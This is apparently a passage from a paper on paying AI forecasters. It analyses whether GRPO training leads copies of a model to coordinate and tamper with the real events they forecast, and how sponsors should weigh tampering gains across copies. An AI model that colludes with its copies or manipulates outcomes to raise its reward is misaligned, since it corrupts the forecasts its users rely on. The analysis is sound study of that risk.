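How developers train a model can affect whether it learns to help its copies. *FutureWorld* used GRPO to compare four attempts to forecast the same real event. If one attempt changed that event, all four scores would depend on the new outcome. Only a forecast that fitted the new outcome better than the others would gain an advantage, much as under joint scoring. Training would therefore not encourage tampering that helped all four attempts equally, though an operator would still profit from it.

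A sponsor should therefore compare the cost of tampering with the total reward for all the copies that might act together. If a firm pays ten copies separately at b = $1,000, it may get only as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters would provide, but their operator could gain ten times as much from tampering as with one copy.
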